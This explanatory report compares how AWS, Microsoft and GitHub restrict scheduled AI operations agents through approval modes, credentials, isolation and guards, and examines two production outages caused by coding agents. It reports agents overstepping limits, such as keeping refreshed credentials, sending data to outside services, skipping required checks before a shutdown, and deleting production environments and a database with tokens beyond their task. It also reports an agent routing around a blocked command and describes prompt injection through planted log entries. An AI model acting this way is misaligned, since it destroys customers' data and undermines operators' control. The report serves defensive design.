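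A narrower role would block the firewall change even after approval, for example if the customer's policy allowed the agent only to add routes to one table. The customer would lose some useful repairs and would have to update the policy as its systems changed. That tradeoff seems reasonable for production accounts, at least until the customer has seen which repairs the agent proposes and how often they are right.

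The ban on deletion prevents some of the worst outcomes, but a change can cause an outage without deleting anything. Reducing a service to zero servers takes it offline, and an incorrect network route can cut it off from its users. A change can also conflict with another repair under way. Google's gateway checks for such conflicts. AWS promises a safety check before each action but doesn't say whether it considers other changes.

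Directed actions have also weakened a defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. An operations agent reads logs, which may contain text from outsiders. In June, AWS put the agent's inability to change resources first among its safeguards against this attack. If a customer has since turned on directed actions, a planted log entry could lead the agent to propose a harmful change and give a plausible reason for it. The narrow session stops the agent from making a different change after approval, but the operator has to recognise that the proposed change is harmful.

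Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* reports that AWS chief executive Matt Garman argued at the company's annual conference in December that approving agents' actions one at a time limits their usefulness. Garman presented Greenlight, a service that derives rules from a company's policies, processes and agents' past behaviour. Greenlight enforces the rules outside the environment where the agents run, so the agents can't bypass them. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS will also give each agent its own verifiable identity. AWS has not announced that Greenlight will replace approvals in its operations agent. If Greenlight did replace them, customers who had accepted the ready-made policy would need to narrow it first, because no operator would be there to reject a bad change.

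## Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent: scheduled tasks, default settings and a redesign after four failures

Microsoft lets customers schedule Azure SRE Agent to change their systems without waiting for approval, which AWS does not appear to allow. The agent works mainly on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The Microsoft blog post *What's new in Azure SRE Agent in the GA release* (dchelupati, 2026) dates the general release to 10 March 2026 and reports that the agent's developers use it every day to sort their own errors. By then Microsoft was running more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services. It credited them with mitigating over 35,000 incidents and saving over 20,000 engineering hours, or about 34 minutes per incident. It did not say how many of those mitigations a person approved or how many went wrong.

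### From a written instruction to a scheduled run

A user sets up a scheduled task by filling in a short form with a name, a frequency, a time and a plain-language description of the work. In the example in Microsoft's *Create and Edit Scheduled Tasks*, the agent checks every resource in one group at 9:00 every morning and counts how many are healthy, in a warning state or critical. If a task would run more often than every 30 minutes for longer than a day, the form shows a cost warning but still creates the task.

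According to *Proactive Monitoring Made Simple with Azure SRE Agent* (dchelupati, 2025), the agent turns the task description into a plan that lists the steps, tools and data sources. It then queries the systems, looks for problems and writes a summary. The description can also say where to send the summary and what to do about any problem. One sample task looks for programs that keep crashing and posts their names to a chat channel. Another asks the agent to flag any publicly reachable resource that should be private, so the agent has to judge which resources should be private.

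According to Microsoft's *Scheduled Tasks*, the agent makes a new plan in every run. Microsoft says it can catch problems such as an error rate that is climbing but still below its alarm threshold, or storage that will reach its limit in three days. The online shop's disk, which was filling up with no alarm, is the same kind of problem.

Each run creates a conversation thread that records the agent's plan, the tools it called and how long each took, the past findings it drew on, and the outcome. A run can also produce files such as spreadsheets and charts. After three failed runs in a row, the system changes the task's status to "Failed". This is at best a narrow circuit breaker, because it counts runs that end in an error. A run that restarts the wrong server without an error would presumably count as a success.

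Users also choose which grade of language model a task uses. Microsoft recommends the cheapest grade for simple, frequent checks, though it says this grade is less accurate. It doesn't describe any rule that stops a user from choosing the cheapest grade for a task that can change production.

### Review and Autonomous modes

Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two settings, neither of which gives the agent additional permissions. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change to Azure infrastructure and waits for someone to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards.

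A new agent defaults to Review, but new scheduled tasks and incident response plans default to Autonomous. With these defaults, an agent asks for approval before restarting a server during a conversation, but might restart it without asking during a scheduled run. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference. One likely reason is that most scheduled tasks are reports, and a task that needed approval overnight would stall until morning.

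Microsoft's advice is more cautious than the default. The company tells customers to start with Review, watch what the agent recommends for two to four weeks, and switch a task to Autonomous only if they always approve its proposals. It recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for daily health checks and cost reports.

Autonomous mode applies to everything the agent does during a run, even if the task is a health check that shouldn't change anything. If the agent finds an unhealthy server and has permission to restart it, only the model's reading of the instructions prevents a restart. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* mentions a third mode, ReadOnly, for agents that only monitor, but a scheduled task offers just Review and Autonomous. A customer who wants only a report therefore has to withhold write permissions from the agent.

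#### What Review mode leaves out

Review mode requires approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure. In either mode, the agent can send emails, post messages and query outside data sources without approval. An email can disclose customer data, and a message can trigger changes by another of the company's systems.

Administrators can partly fill this gap. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes rules that allow a tool, deny it or make the agent ask first. A "deny" rule applies in both Review and Autonomous modes. An "ask" rule pauses the agent in Review mode, but in Autonomous mode the system approves the request automatically. An administrator who writes an "ask" rule for emails may believe that every email needs approval, while scheduled tasks in Autonomous mode continue to send them without it. Any user can also add an "allow" rule for a single conversation, which lets the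 tool run without approval even in Review mode, unless an administrator has denied it.

A stricter option is a custom check that runs before the agent uses a tool and can require a person's approval in either mode. But Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* warns that if the check crashes, the action proceeds by default, and customers have to change that setting for checks that matter. Helper agents that the main agent starts can't pause for approval, so if a check requires approval before one of them acts, the system blocks the action.

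#### Who can approve, and when the system checks

According to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, only users with the Administrator role can approve changes. Standard Users can talk to the agent, request changes, and create, edit or delete scheduled tasks. A change requested by a Standard User therefore needs a second person's approval, but an Administrator can request and approve the same change.

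Scheduled tasks weaken the separation. When a Standard User creates a task through Azure's programming interface, the system rejects any mode more permissive than the agent's general setting, but an Administrator can choose one. The system checks this only at creation, and later edits and runs keep the task's existing mode.

Suppose the shop's agent is set to Review, and an Administrator creates an Autonomous task that reports on disk space. A month later, a Standard User edits the description so that the agent also restarts the database when the disk is nearly full. Standard Users can edit tasks but cannot approve a restart. The next run is still Autonomous, so if the agent has permission to restart the database, it may do so without approval.

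The same gap can arise without an edit. Existing tasks keep their Autonomous setting when an Administrator changes jobs and loses the role, or when the company returns its agent to Review. Checking the role and the agent's setting again at each run would help, as would returning a task to Review whenever someone without the Administrator role edits it.

### Four failures without an attacker

In August 2026, after running the agent in production for a year, Microsoft published an account of four failures that had led it to redesign the system. Mehta (2026), an engineering manager at the company, wrote the account, titled *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*.

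In the first failure, the agent was preparing code changes during an early test when its temporary credential for GitHub, a service that stores code, expired. The agent obtained a new one and kept it for later use, although the surrounding system was supposed to decide which credentials it received. In the second, someone asked the agent to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert, and it sent the image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The image was test data, but it could have been a customer's.

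In the third failure, the agent found a password or similar secret in a customer's code. It quoted the secret in its findings and saved it to its memory, with a note never to use it. Anyone changing the customer's passwords later would not have known to look there. The fourth failure affected a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. The agent had instructions to shut down such machines only after five safety checks. The logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent recalled an earlier case in which a shutdown had been safe and shut the machine down anyway.

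Microsoft stresses that nobody attacked the agent in any of these cases. In each one, the agent was trying to complete its task and the environment permitted a bad way of doing so. Microsoft concluded that an agent will eventually do whatever its environment allows, so the limits belong outside the agent, where the model's reasoning can't affect them. Microsoft has not published how many runs produced these four failures, so readers can't calculate an error rate. The failures do show that careful instructions aren't always enough in ordinary use, since the agent had been told about the five checks and had warned itself about the secret.

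### Isolated execution

The original design ran the model's code on the same machine as the software that controlled the agent, managed credentials and enforced the rules. The code shared that software's files and network connection. Coding assistants often work this way, but their users are usually present to notice a problem.

Microsoft now keeps the agent's reasoning and control software in one environment and runs its commands and model-written code in a separate small virtual machine set aside for that agent. Inside the virtual machine, the agent can still read files and start programs, but it can't alter the controls outside. Microsoft chose virtual machines over containers, a lighter form of isolation, because containers on one computer share the core of its operating system. According to Microsoft's June documentation, each use of a tool also starts a new process, which the system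 ends when the tool finishes, so one tool can't read another's settings.

The new design also blocks outgoing connections unless a rule permits them. If the agent tried to send the screenshot to the text-recognition service again, the connection would fail.

Some customers may not have this protection. In June, Microsoft's documentation listed "Unrestricted" as the default of three network modes, while recommending it only for short-lived test systems without sensitive data. The August account describes blocking by default, so Microsoft may have changed the setting in between, or the account may describe a configuration that customers have to select. Customers can also send the agent's traffic through their own private network, a feature that Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) announced as generally available four days after the account appeared. A company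 with production data should check whether the stricter mode is on.

### Credentials the agent can use but not hold

The agent's tools have to log in to GitHub, Azure and other services, so isolation alone does not protect the credentials they use. Any program in the virtual machine could read real credentials placed there. Blocking unfamiliar websites would not fully prevent misuse, because a stolen credential would be useful on the same services the agent needs to reach.

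Microsoft gives each tool a placeholder instead of a real credential. When a tool sends a request, the placeholder goes with it to a proxy, a separate program that handles all outgoing traffic. The proxy checks the request, replaces the placeholder with a real short-lived credential and sends the request on. Each placeholder works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. For example, a placeholder for sending changes to one branch of a code repository can't be used to open another repository or change the first one's settings. If the GitHub credential expires, the system outside the virtual machine renews it, and the agent never receives the replacement.

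AWS also issues a narrow credential for each approved change, but Microsoft's design keeps the credential out of the agent's execution environment. Microsoft is less strict when an Administrator lends the agent their own permissions. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, the agent can request this when its own permissions are insufficient. During a "deep investigation", the system reuses the Administrator's credential for every operation, so one grant can cover many calls.

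The proxy protects the credentials that the agent uses to log in, but it doesn't remove secrets from the material the agent reads. The third failure began with a secret in a customer's code, and logs and configuration files can contain passwords too. In August, Microsoft was still internally testing a filter that inspects each tool's output and removes sensitive text before the model receives it. Even when finished, the filter will remove only the secrets it recognises, so it may miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. Microsoft also blocks every command for Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and keys.

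### Approval based on operation, target and evidence

A properly isolated agent with a valid credential can still make the wrong change. For example, the agent had the authority to shut down the virtual machine, but it did so without good reason.

As with draining a cell at Google, the risk depends on the circumstances as well as the command. Microsoft therefore wants a separate guard, outside the agent's reasoning, to judge each proposed change on three points:

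- **The operation.** Restarting a machine usually causes a short interruption, while shutting one down stops its work until somebody starts it again.
- **The target.** A disposable test machine matters less than one that other services depend on.
- **The evidence.** The guard considers whether the facts behind the change are current and whether more than one source supports them.

The change goes ahead if the risk is low and the evidence is current. If the target is critical or the evidence is insufficient, the agent must stop for a person's review.

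Microsoft has not listed the five checks in the virtual machine case, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose the agent must confirm that nobody is logged in, that the processor has been idle for a week, and that the owner has marked the machine as unused. It must then search the logs to confirm that no scheduled job has run there in the past month and that no other service has contacted it. The first three checks pass, but the logging service then fails, so the last two have no result.

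The operation is a shutdown, which is more serious than a restart. Without the missing checks, the agent can't be sure the target is unimportant. A machine that runs the payroll once a month could look idle the rest of the time and pass the first three checks. A memory of an earlier safe shutdown doesn't show what this machine is doing today, so it can't replace the missing checks. Under Microsoft's rule, insufficient evidence is enough by itself to stop the change, even if the target turns out to be a test machine. The agent would send the case to an engineer or wait for the logs to return. If all five checks had passed on a disposable machine, the guard could have let the shutdown proceed unattended.

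This rule would have prevented the failure if the guard could detect that two checks were missing. Microsoft doesn't explain how the guard gets its evidence. If it relied on the agent's summary, the agent might present the old case as proof and leave out the failed checks. Microsoft also doesn't say whether a language model does the scoring. A simple program that allowed a machine to be shut down only after five fresh results would have been enough here, but engineers would have to write such a rule for each kind of change.

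The same weakness can affect a human reviewer. Microsoft's documentation includes a sample proposal to restart an application at 03:47 because it is using 94% of its memory. Under "Evidence", the agent lists the rising memory use, the absence of recent releases, and a past incident in which a restart solved a similar problem. The first two are current observations, but the third is the kind of reasoning that went wrong with the virtual machine, and a tired engineer could easily give it equal weight. A better proposal would separate current readings from past incidents and list any checks the agent could not complete.

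Microsoft calls this layer the least settled part of its design and is still building it. The company has not published how often the guard lets a harmful change through or blocks a useful one.

### Authority no wider than the caller's

People with different permissions may use the same agent. If the agent has broad permissions and follows everyone's requests, a junior employee can use it to do things the company would not let them do directly. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone with less.

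Shared memory can cause the same problem more slowly. A user might tell the agent that the payroll machine is safe to shut down at weekends. If the agent stores that claim and recalls it in an Administrator's session, the user has influenced a decision they had no right to make.

Microsoft's rule is that the system may narrow a caller's authority but the agent must never widen it. Before the agent starts reasoning, the system uses the caller's role to select the agent's tools, the resources it can reach, the memory it can read or change, the credentials it can use and the actions that need approval. An Administrator can delegate more authority, but only explicitly.

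The rule is harder to apply to scheduled runs because nobody is calling the agent when they start. The caller could be the person who created the task, the last person who edited it, or the agent itself. Microsoft did not specify which in its August account. According to its documentation, the agent first tries an action with its own identity, and the task keeps the mode its creator chose. Under that arrangement, instructions from the Standard User who edited the shop's disk report would run with more authority than that user has. Microsoft's fourth layer is supposed to prevent this, but in late October the documentation still described the check at creation as the only one.

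In November, Microsoft announced that the agent would have its own identity in Entra, the company's system for managing accounts. As at Google, a separate identity helps investigators tell the agent's actions from a person's, but it doesn't determine whose authority should limit a scheduled run.

### Which approval rule applies now

In its August account, Microsoft wrote that the current rule in production requires human approval for every change, while the agent can read data freely and can't delete anything. This conflicts with the default for scheduled tasks. Microsoft had documented in June that they default to Autonomous, which "lets the agent act without approval", and the documentation still listed that default in late October. In November, when Microsoft extended the agent's investigations to AWS and Google Cloud, it again named run modes and tool rules as the controls that determine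 when the agent needs approval.

Customers should therefore assume the documented default, which lets a scheduled task change Azure resources without approval unless someone sets it to Review or the agent lacks permission. The August statement may describe Review mode or the way Microsoft runs the agent on its own services. The account isn't fully consistent on this point, because it says the unfinished third layer already lets the agent take low-risk actions during scheduled tasks without a person present.

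The agent's permissions reduce the practical difference between the two statements. When customers create an agent, they choose between a Reader level and a Privileged level, which adds write permissions suited to the resources in the selected groups. If a Reader agent tries to restart a server, Azure refuses, and the agent has to ask an Administrator to lend it permission. This applies to scheduled runs as well. For most changes to Azure resources, the result depends on both settings:

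| The agent's permissions on the resource | Task in Review mode | Task in Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | An Administrator must lend permission | An Administrator must lend permission |
| Read and write | An Administrator must approve | The agent makes the change, then reports it |

Only the last cell contradicts the August statement, but it applies to customers who want automatic repairs. They have to grant write permissions, and every new scheduled task then runs without approval by default.

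The Reader level also has an exception. Microsoft gives every agent the Monitoring Contributor role across the whole subscription, the account that holds a customer's Azure resources. The role lets the agent acknowledge and close alerts and update monitoring settings, so Microsoft's statement that agents "cannot take actions" by default is too strong. A Reader agent on an Autonomous task may be unable to restart a server but still have permission to close the alert about it. Closing the alert, like raising an alarm threshold, could prevent an engineer from being notified of an outage.

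At the other end of the range, Microsoft says the agent can run any operation available through Azure's command-line tool, subject to its permissions and a few fixed blocks. These blocks cover deletions and Key Vault commands. The agent also respects management locks, which customers can place on important resources to prevent any modification. Microsoft's examples of changes the agent could make include assigning roles, which would alter what a person or program may do. AWS's guardrails are stricter about such changes.

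For the shop's database, a cautious setup would give the agent read-only permissions, put a lock on the server and set the task to Review. If the company later decides to let the agent restart one service on its own, it can give the agent a custom role for that service alone. For the same reason, Microsoft recommends starting with permissions on a single resource.

### Microsoft's argument against approving every step

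Microsoft accepts that people should approve serious, irreversible changes. It objects to requiring approval for every meaningful action, because then "the human is still operating the system one click at a time". An agent may use tools hundreds of times during one incident and revise its plan between any two uses. The agent saves little work if a person must approve every step, but it can depart from the plan without further review if the person approves only the initial version. Microsoft prefers to check each change as it happens and send only the risky ones to a person.

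The argument against requiring approval for every use of a tool is strong, but few designers propose such a rule. Most of an investigation is reading logs and measurements, which Microsoft's agent already does without approval. The burden of approval therefore depends on how many changes the agent makes in a typical incident, which Microsoft hasn't published. If it makes only one, such as a restart, approving it is a small burden during the day. At 03:47, requiring approval may mean waking an engineer or leaving the application in trouble until morning, so automatic repair is much more valuable then.

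Microsoft also argues that better models will still need outside limits. A better model should make fewer mistakes, so the guard could let more changes through. But one mistake can do as much damage as before, because the damage depends on the agent's permissions and network access, which stay the same when a customer switches models.

The outside limits have also had gaps. Microsoft admits that blocking an action through one tool didn't always block the same action through another. It also found that an external tool server, a program that gives the agent extra functions, could add functions after a customer had approved it, and nothing detected the change. Microsoft says it has closed both gaps and continues to find others. A customer who relies on these controls should test whether they prevent a harmful result in every way the agent could cause it, and repeat the test whenever somebody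 adds a tool.

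## GitHub Agentic Workflows: an agent that can propose changes but cannot make them

By default, GitHub gives its scheduled agents no means of making a change, even one that a person has approved. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent records the change it wants and then stops running, and separate software checks the request and carries it out. By contrast, AWS lends its agent a narrow credential for each approved operation, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, uses a proxy that adds a real credential to its agent's requests. GitHub's product left public preview on 28 October 2026, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026). Its agents mostly maintain code, so a bad fix usually has to pass review and go out in a software release before it can affect production.

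### From a text file to a fixed job

A workflow is one text file with two parts. The settings at the top specify when the agent runs, what it may read, which websites it may contact and which kinds of change it may request. The instructions below them are in ordinary prose. A compiler turns the file into a job for GitHub Actions, the service that projects already use to build and test their code. Adding "daily" to the settings schedules the job to run every day. In *GH-AWTrace*, Khelifi, Li and colleagues (2026) found about 25,000 of these workflows in 5,051 code repositories. Of the 6,040 workflows whose logs they recovered, 79% had run on a schedule.

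The compiler rejects invalid settings. In its default strict mode, it also refuses to give the agent write permissions or let it contact a group of websites through a wildcard. The settings stay fixed until someone recompiles the file, but the job reloads the instructions on every run, according to GitHub's FAQ. Someone who rewrites a reporting task as a repair task therefore changes what the agent attempts, but not which kinds of change the job will apply. Azure SRE Agent lacks that protection when someone edits an Autonomous task.

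People often revise the settings. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) tracked 43 projects for four months. In the median project, 74.5% of later edits touched the settings and 50% touched the instructions. Many of the edits to settings may have changed only the schedule or model. But of the 365 projects in the wider sample, 108 took the text of at least one workflow from another repository, so recompiling could bring in limits that someone outside the project had loosened.

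### A failed build, from scan to draft fix

The project behind .NET, Microsoft's platform for running programs, uses three of these workflows to deal with failed builds and tests. Khelifi and colleagues report that every 12 hours an agent investigates recent failures and files issues, entries in the project's public list of problems. A second agent reads the issues and tries to repair the code. If it finds a fix, it proposes a draft pull request, a set of code changes that nobody can merge into the project until someone marks it ready. Otherwise it asks the code's owners for help. The agents check existing issues and pull requests before they start, which helps them avoid proposing the same repair twice.

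Suppose a test starts failing because it allows a server one second to reply and the server now takes two. The repair agent decides to raise the test's limit to five seconds.

The agent runs in a container with read-only access to the repository. GitHub's *Under the hood* says the engineers assumed that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, so they gave it no secrets. A proxy holds the key for the language model, a gateway holds the credentials for other tools, and a firewall blocks every website that the workflow's author has not listed. In public repositories, the gateway also hides issues and comments written by people outside the project, unless the workflow's author turns that filter off.

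The agent edits its own copy of the test and asks to open a pull request, but nothing changes on GitHub yet. The system stores the request as data, with a patch listing the altered lines, and the agent's job ends.

Fixed filters then remove secrets and links to unapproved sites, and drop any kind of request that the author did not declare. A second model checks the request, the patch and the original instructions for leaked passwords, malicious code and signs that someone misled the agent. If it finds a threat, the run normally stops before writing anything. The run also stops if the check crashes, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, whereas a crashed check in Azure SRE Agent lets the action proceed by default. The check uses the same model as the agent unless the author chooses another, so both may miss the same things. The author can also switch the check off.

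Finally, a new job with permission to open pull requests applies the patch to a separate branch of the code. If other people have changed the same lines since the agent started, the job opens the pull request against the older version and leaves the reviewer to resolve the conflict.

By default, a pull request from one of these agents doesn't start the project's automated tests, because GitHub stops its bot from triggering further jobs to prevent endless loops. The reviewer may therefore have less evidence than usual. This is awkward when the agent repairs failed builds, since the reviewer may be judging a fix that only the agent has tried. The workflow's author can supply an extra credential that starts the tests.

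The third .NET agent reviews the other two every day and proposes edits to their instructions. After maintainers rejected an attempt to change a cryptography test, this agent proposed a rule that sends such cases to specialists. The system couldn't push the change, so it saved the proposal as an issue. The rule took effect only after people reviewed and merged it.

### Caps and logs

By default, an agent can open one pull request per run, with at most 100 changed files and a patch of up to about one megabyte. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the job also rejects patches to protected files, including lists of the outside software a project depends on, the agents' own instruction files and the folder that holds the workflows. Workflow authors can relax all of these limits.

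GitHub also limits the agent's time and spending. According to *Rate Limiting Controls*, the agent has 20 minutes per run. The default budget is 1,000 credits ($10) per run and 5,000 credits a day per workflow, after which GitHub skips the agent. That is generous for an agent that runs twice a day, but one that ran every 15 minutes, like AWS's AgentWatch, would have an average of about 52 cents per run. A few long investigations early in the night could use up the daily budget and leave the system unmonitored until morning.

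The firewall logs network requests, the proxy logs calls to the model, and the gateway logs each use of a tool. GitHub also saves the prompts, the requested changes and the patches. These records can show an agent changing its approach. In one run that Khelifi and colleagues examined, from Microsoft's PowerToys project, the system refused the command an agent had used to publish a summary. The agent wrote "Let me use a different approach" and published the summary in a way that wasn't blocked. This was probably harmless, since publishing the summary was the agent's task, but Microsoft found the same kind of gap in the blocks on its own agent. GitHub deletes the logs of public workflows after 90 days at most, so a project has to copy them to keep them longer.

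### What the separation guarantees

Under the default settings, the agent can't write to the repository or reveal a credential it never received, even if its diagnosis is wrong or an attacker has planted instructions in something it read. GitHub's *Security Architecture* extends this guarantee to an agent that an attacker fully controls, provided that the virtual machine, the containers and the trusted programs around the agent all work properly.

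The separation doesn't ensure that a proposed change is good. Allowing five seconds would make the failing test pass, but if the server slowed down because of a new bug, the patch would hide the bug and let it reach users. The patch is small, of a declared kind, and free of secrets and malicious code, so it would pass every automatic check. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have to ask why the server had slowed down.

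Read-only access doesn't guarantee confidentiality either. SiliconANGLE's *'GitLost' vulnerability let GitHub's AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reported that security researchers had shown how an outsider could mislead an agent into disclosing private code.

How well these limits hold depends on the person who writes the workflow. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that workflow authors can grant the agent direct write permission or add their own jobs, and that the checks on declared outputs cover neither. For example, a workflow in the KubeStellar project that labels issues has direct permission to write to them, although it also declares a labelling output with a limit of three.

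A workflow's author can also mistake an instruction for a limit. In Microsoft's ASP.NET Core project, an agent has prose instructions to post at most one comment, and a setting enforces that maximum. Without the setting, a confused agent could post more. Khelifi and colleagues labelled the instructions in 288 files and found that only 9.4% addressed planted commands. The other workflows may still have had defences in their settings, which are the stronger protection but which the researchers didn't label.

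### Which outputs wait for a person

An agent's proposed code must be merged to take effect, and none of the nine pull request outputs that GitHub lists can merge it. During the technical preview, GitHub said that agents' pull requests would always need human approval, according to ITdaily's *GitHub launches Agentic Workflows for automated repository management*. A project's own rules could still weaken this safeguard. A workflow's author can let an agent submit approving reviews, although GitHub recommends allowing only comments. If the project counts an agent's approval and merges code automatically after one approval, one agent could get another's code merged without human review.

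Other outputs take effect as soon as the automatic checks pass. An agent can open issues, post comments and add labels if the author has declared those outputs. It can also close a pull request, mark a reviewer's objection as resolved, or add code to an open pull request. Adding code requires some care, because a person may have read the earlier version and not notice the addition.

The agent's most direct route to production is an output that starts another workflow. If that workflow releases software or restarts a server, the agent can trigger the release or restart without a merge. GitHub allows one such start per run by default and advises workflow authors to require approval when production is involved. A GitHub Actions setting holds the job until a named reviewer approves it, and the agent can't influence that approval. Workflow authors can require the same approval for every output,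 but they have to add the requirement themselves.

### How often maintainers accept the proposals

The best acceptance figures come from GitHub's own developers, who had built more than 100 workflows by January 2026. *Meet the Workflows* (2026), GitHub's series of posts about them, reports how many pull requests people merged from each workflow.

| Workflow | Task | Merged | Proposed | Share merged |
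|---|---|---|---|---|
| CI Doctor | Investigates failed builds and tests | 9 | 13 | 69.2% |
| Plan Command | Splits a problem into smaller tasks | 514 | 761 | 67.5% |
| Discussion Task Miner | Finds tasks in discussions | 60 | 105 | 57.1% |
| CLI Consistency Checker | Finds errors in a command-line tool | 80 | 102 | 78.4% |
| CI Coach | Speeds up builds and tests | 9 | 9 | 100% |

CI Doctor is the closest to a repair agent, but it made only 13 proposals, so its long-run merge rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 87%. Plan Command supplies most of the data, but it is not a scheduled agent because GitHub starts it when a developer asks. GitHub's *Welcome to Peli's Agent Factory* (2026) explains that the developers used these workflows mostly on the code of Agentic Workflows itself. The reviewers therefore knew the code and the agents unusually well. By comparison, Microsoft merged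 535 of 878 pull requests (61%) in the main .NET repository over ten months from Copilot coding agent, which developers usually start by hand.

A merge doesn't show that the agent's version was right, because a maintainer may have changed it first. In August, a weekly agent in one of Microsoft's Azure repositories read the feedback on 49 pull requests and proposed new rules for the project's coding assistant, including one to keep passwords out of logs. A maintainer refined the proposal before merging it. None of these figures measures how many merged changes later caused a fault.

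Many runs never produce a proposal. Of the logs that Khelifi and colleagues collected, 31.7% came from runs that failed, though the agent was not always the cause. In one failed run, the .NET scanner had just identified a new network fault when the model's provider rejected its login. The scanner retried once, failed again and stopped.

### The delay, and an outage at night

With a scan every 12 hours, a failed build waits six hours on average before an agent looks at it. It then waits for the repair agent's next run and for a reviewer. This delay is acceptable for most projects because the faulty code usually hasn't reached users. GitHub also runs only one agent job at a time for each AI provider by default, so an urgent investigation may queue behind a documentation update.

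An outage leaves much less time. At 03:00, the online shop's disk is six hours from full because its clean-up job has broken. A workflow could find the fault in the job's code and open a pull request by 03:20, but nobody would be woken to review it. If an engineer merges it at 09:30, the shop has already been down for half an hour, and the disk stays full until the repaired job is released and runs. A sudden failure would be worse, which is why Google sends urgent repairs through a gateway that can act during the incident. GitHub has built agents modelled on CI Doctor and says they investigate outages of its own site, but it doesn't mention repairs.

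A team that needs a faster response could write a fixed job that returns the shop to its previous release, and let the agent start it without approval. The agent would still have no write access and could start the job only once per run. But if the agent made a wrong diagnosis at 03:00, the job would undo a healthy release while everyone was asleep, and on a 15-minute schedule the agent could start it again at 03:15.

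## Two production losses caused by broad permissions

Two companies each had a live system fail after an AI coding agent changed it directly, one in December 2025 and the other in April 2026. A person had given each agent its task, so neither was running on a schedule. According to the published accounts, both agents turned a small repair into a destructive change that their credentials allowed. A scheduled agent with the same credentials could do the same when nobody is present.

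### Cost Explorer, December 2025

In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that a customer-facing AWS system had been interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let AWS's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. The newspaper also described a second outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another AWS coding tool.

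Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and not AI. The interruption affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

Both sides accept that Cost Explorer failed in one region in December, and that an engineer using an AI tool had too much access. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) quotes Amazon's statement that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Neither side disputes that AWS then required peer review for production access.

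Amazon and the newspaper's sources disagree mainly about the cause. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", while the sources blamed engineers for letting an agent work without intervention. The disagreement about a second outage may be smaller than it looks, because Amazon also said that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service", so an internal system could still have failed. Amazon's published reply neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything, so that claim, the most important in the story, rests on unnamed sources. The reply also called the interruption "brief" without giving a duration.

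Amazon also said that Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default, but AWS's documentation is less clear. Kiro's *Autopilot*, a page from August 2026, describes a default mode in which the agent runs commands "without asking for approval at each step". But AWS's security page for Kiro says that by default the agent needs approval before running any command. Neither page shows how the engineer had set up Kiro in December. Kiro's *Security considerations* warns that a request to "optimize" a customer's servers might lead the agent to terminate running ones.

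If the Financial Times account is right, a different limit could have broken each link in the chain:

- **The engineers let Kiro work without intervening.** Required approval for each command would have put the deletion in front of one of them.
- **Kiro chose to delete the environment.** A ban on deletion enforced outside the model, like the one AWS now applies to its operations agent, would have blocked the command.
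- **Kiro inherited the engineer's broad role.** With its own identity and a role limited to the task, it would have lacked the permission.
- **Nobody else had to agree.** A second reviewer could have rejected the plan.
- **Recovery took 13 hours.** A rehearsed way to rebuild the environment might have shortened the outage, though neither side has explained the delay.

AWS's new peer review addresses the fourth link, but Amazon describes it as review for production access, which may not cover each change. A colleague who approves an engineer's access at 10:00 won't necessarily see that Kiro is about to delete an environment at 10:20.

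### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The fullest account of its loss is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Crane, wrote the day after the deletion. On Friday 24 April, the company was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch.

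Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed an access token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also worked for every other operation in the account. With a single request to Railway, the agent deleted the volume in nine seconds, by Crane's count. The volume held the production database, and the backups that customers could see disappeared with it.

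On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the missing data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway did recover the data and that Crane announced this on Monday 27 April.

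Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, agrees with Crane's on the main sequence of events but differs on two points. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited at all. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the token-creation screen didn't make this obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access. Both may be partly right, since a token limited to staging would have protected production, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe an ordinary token that can only change domains.

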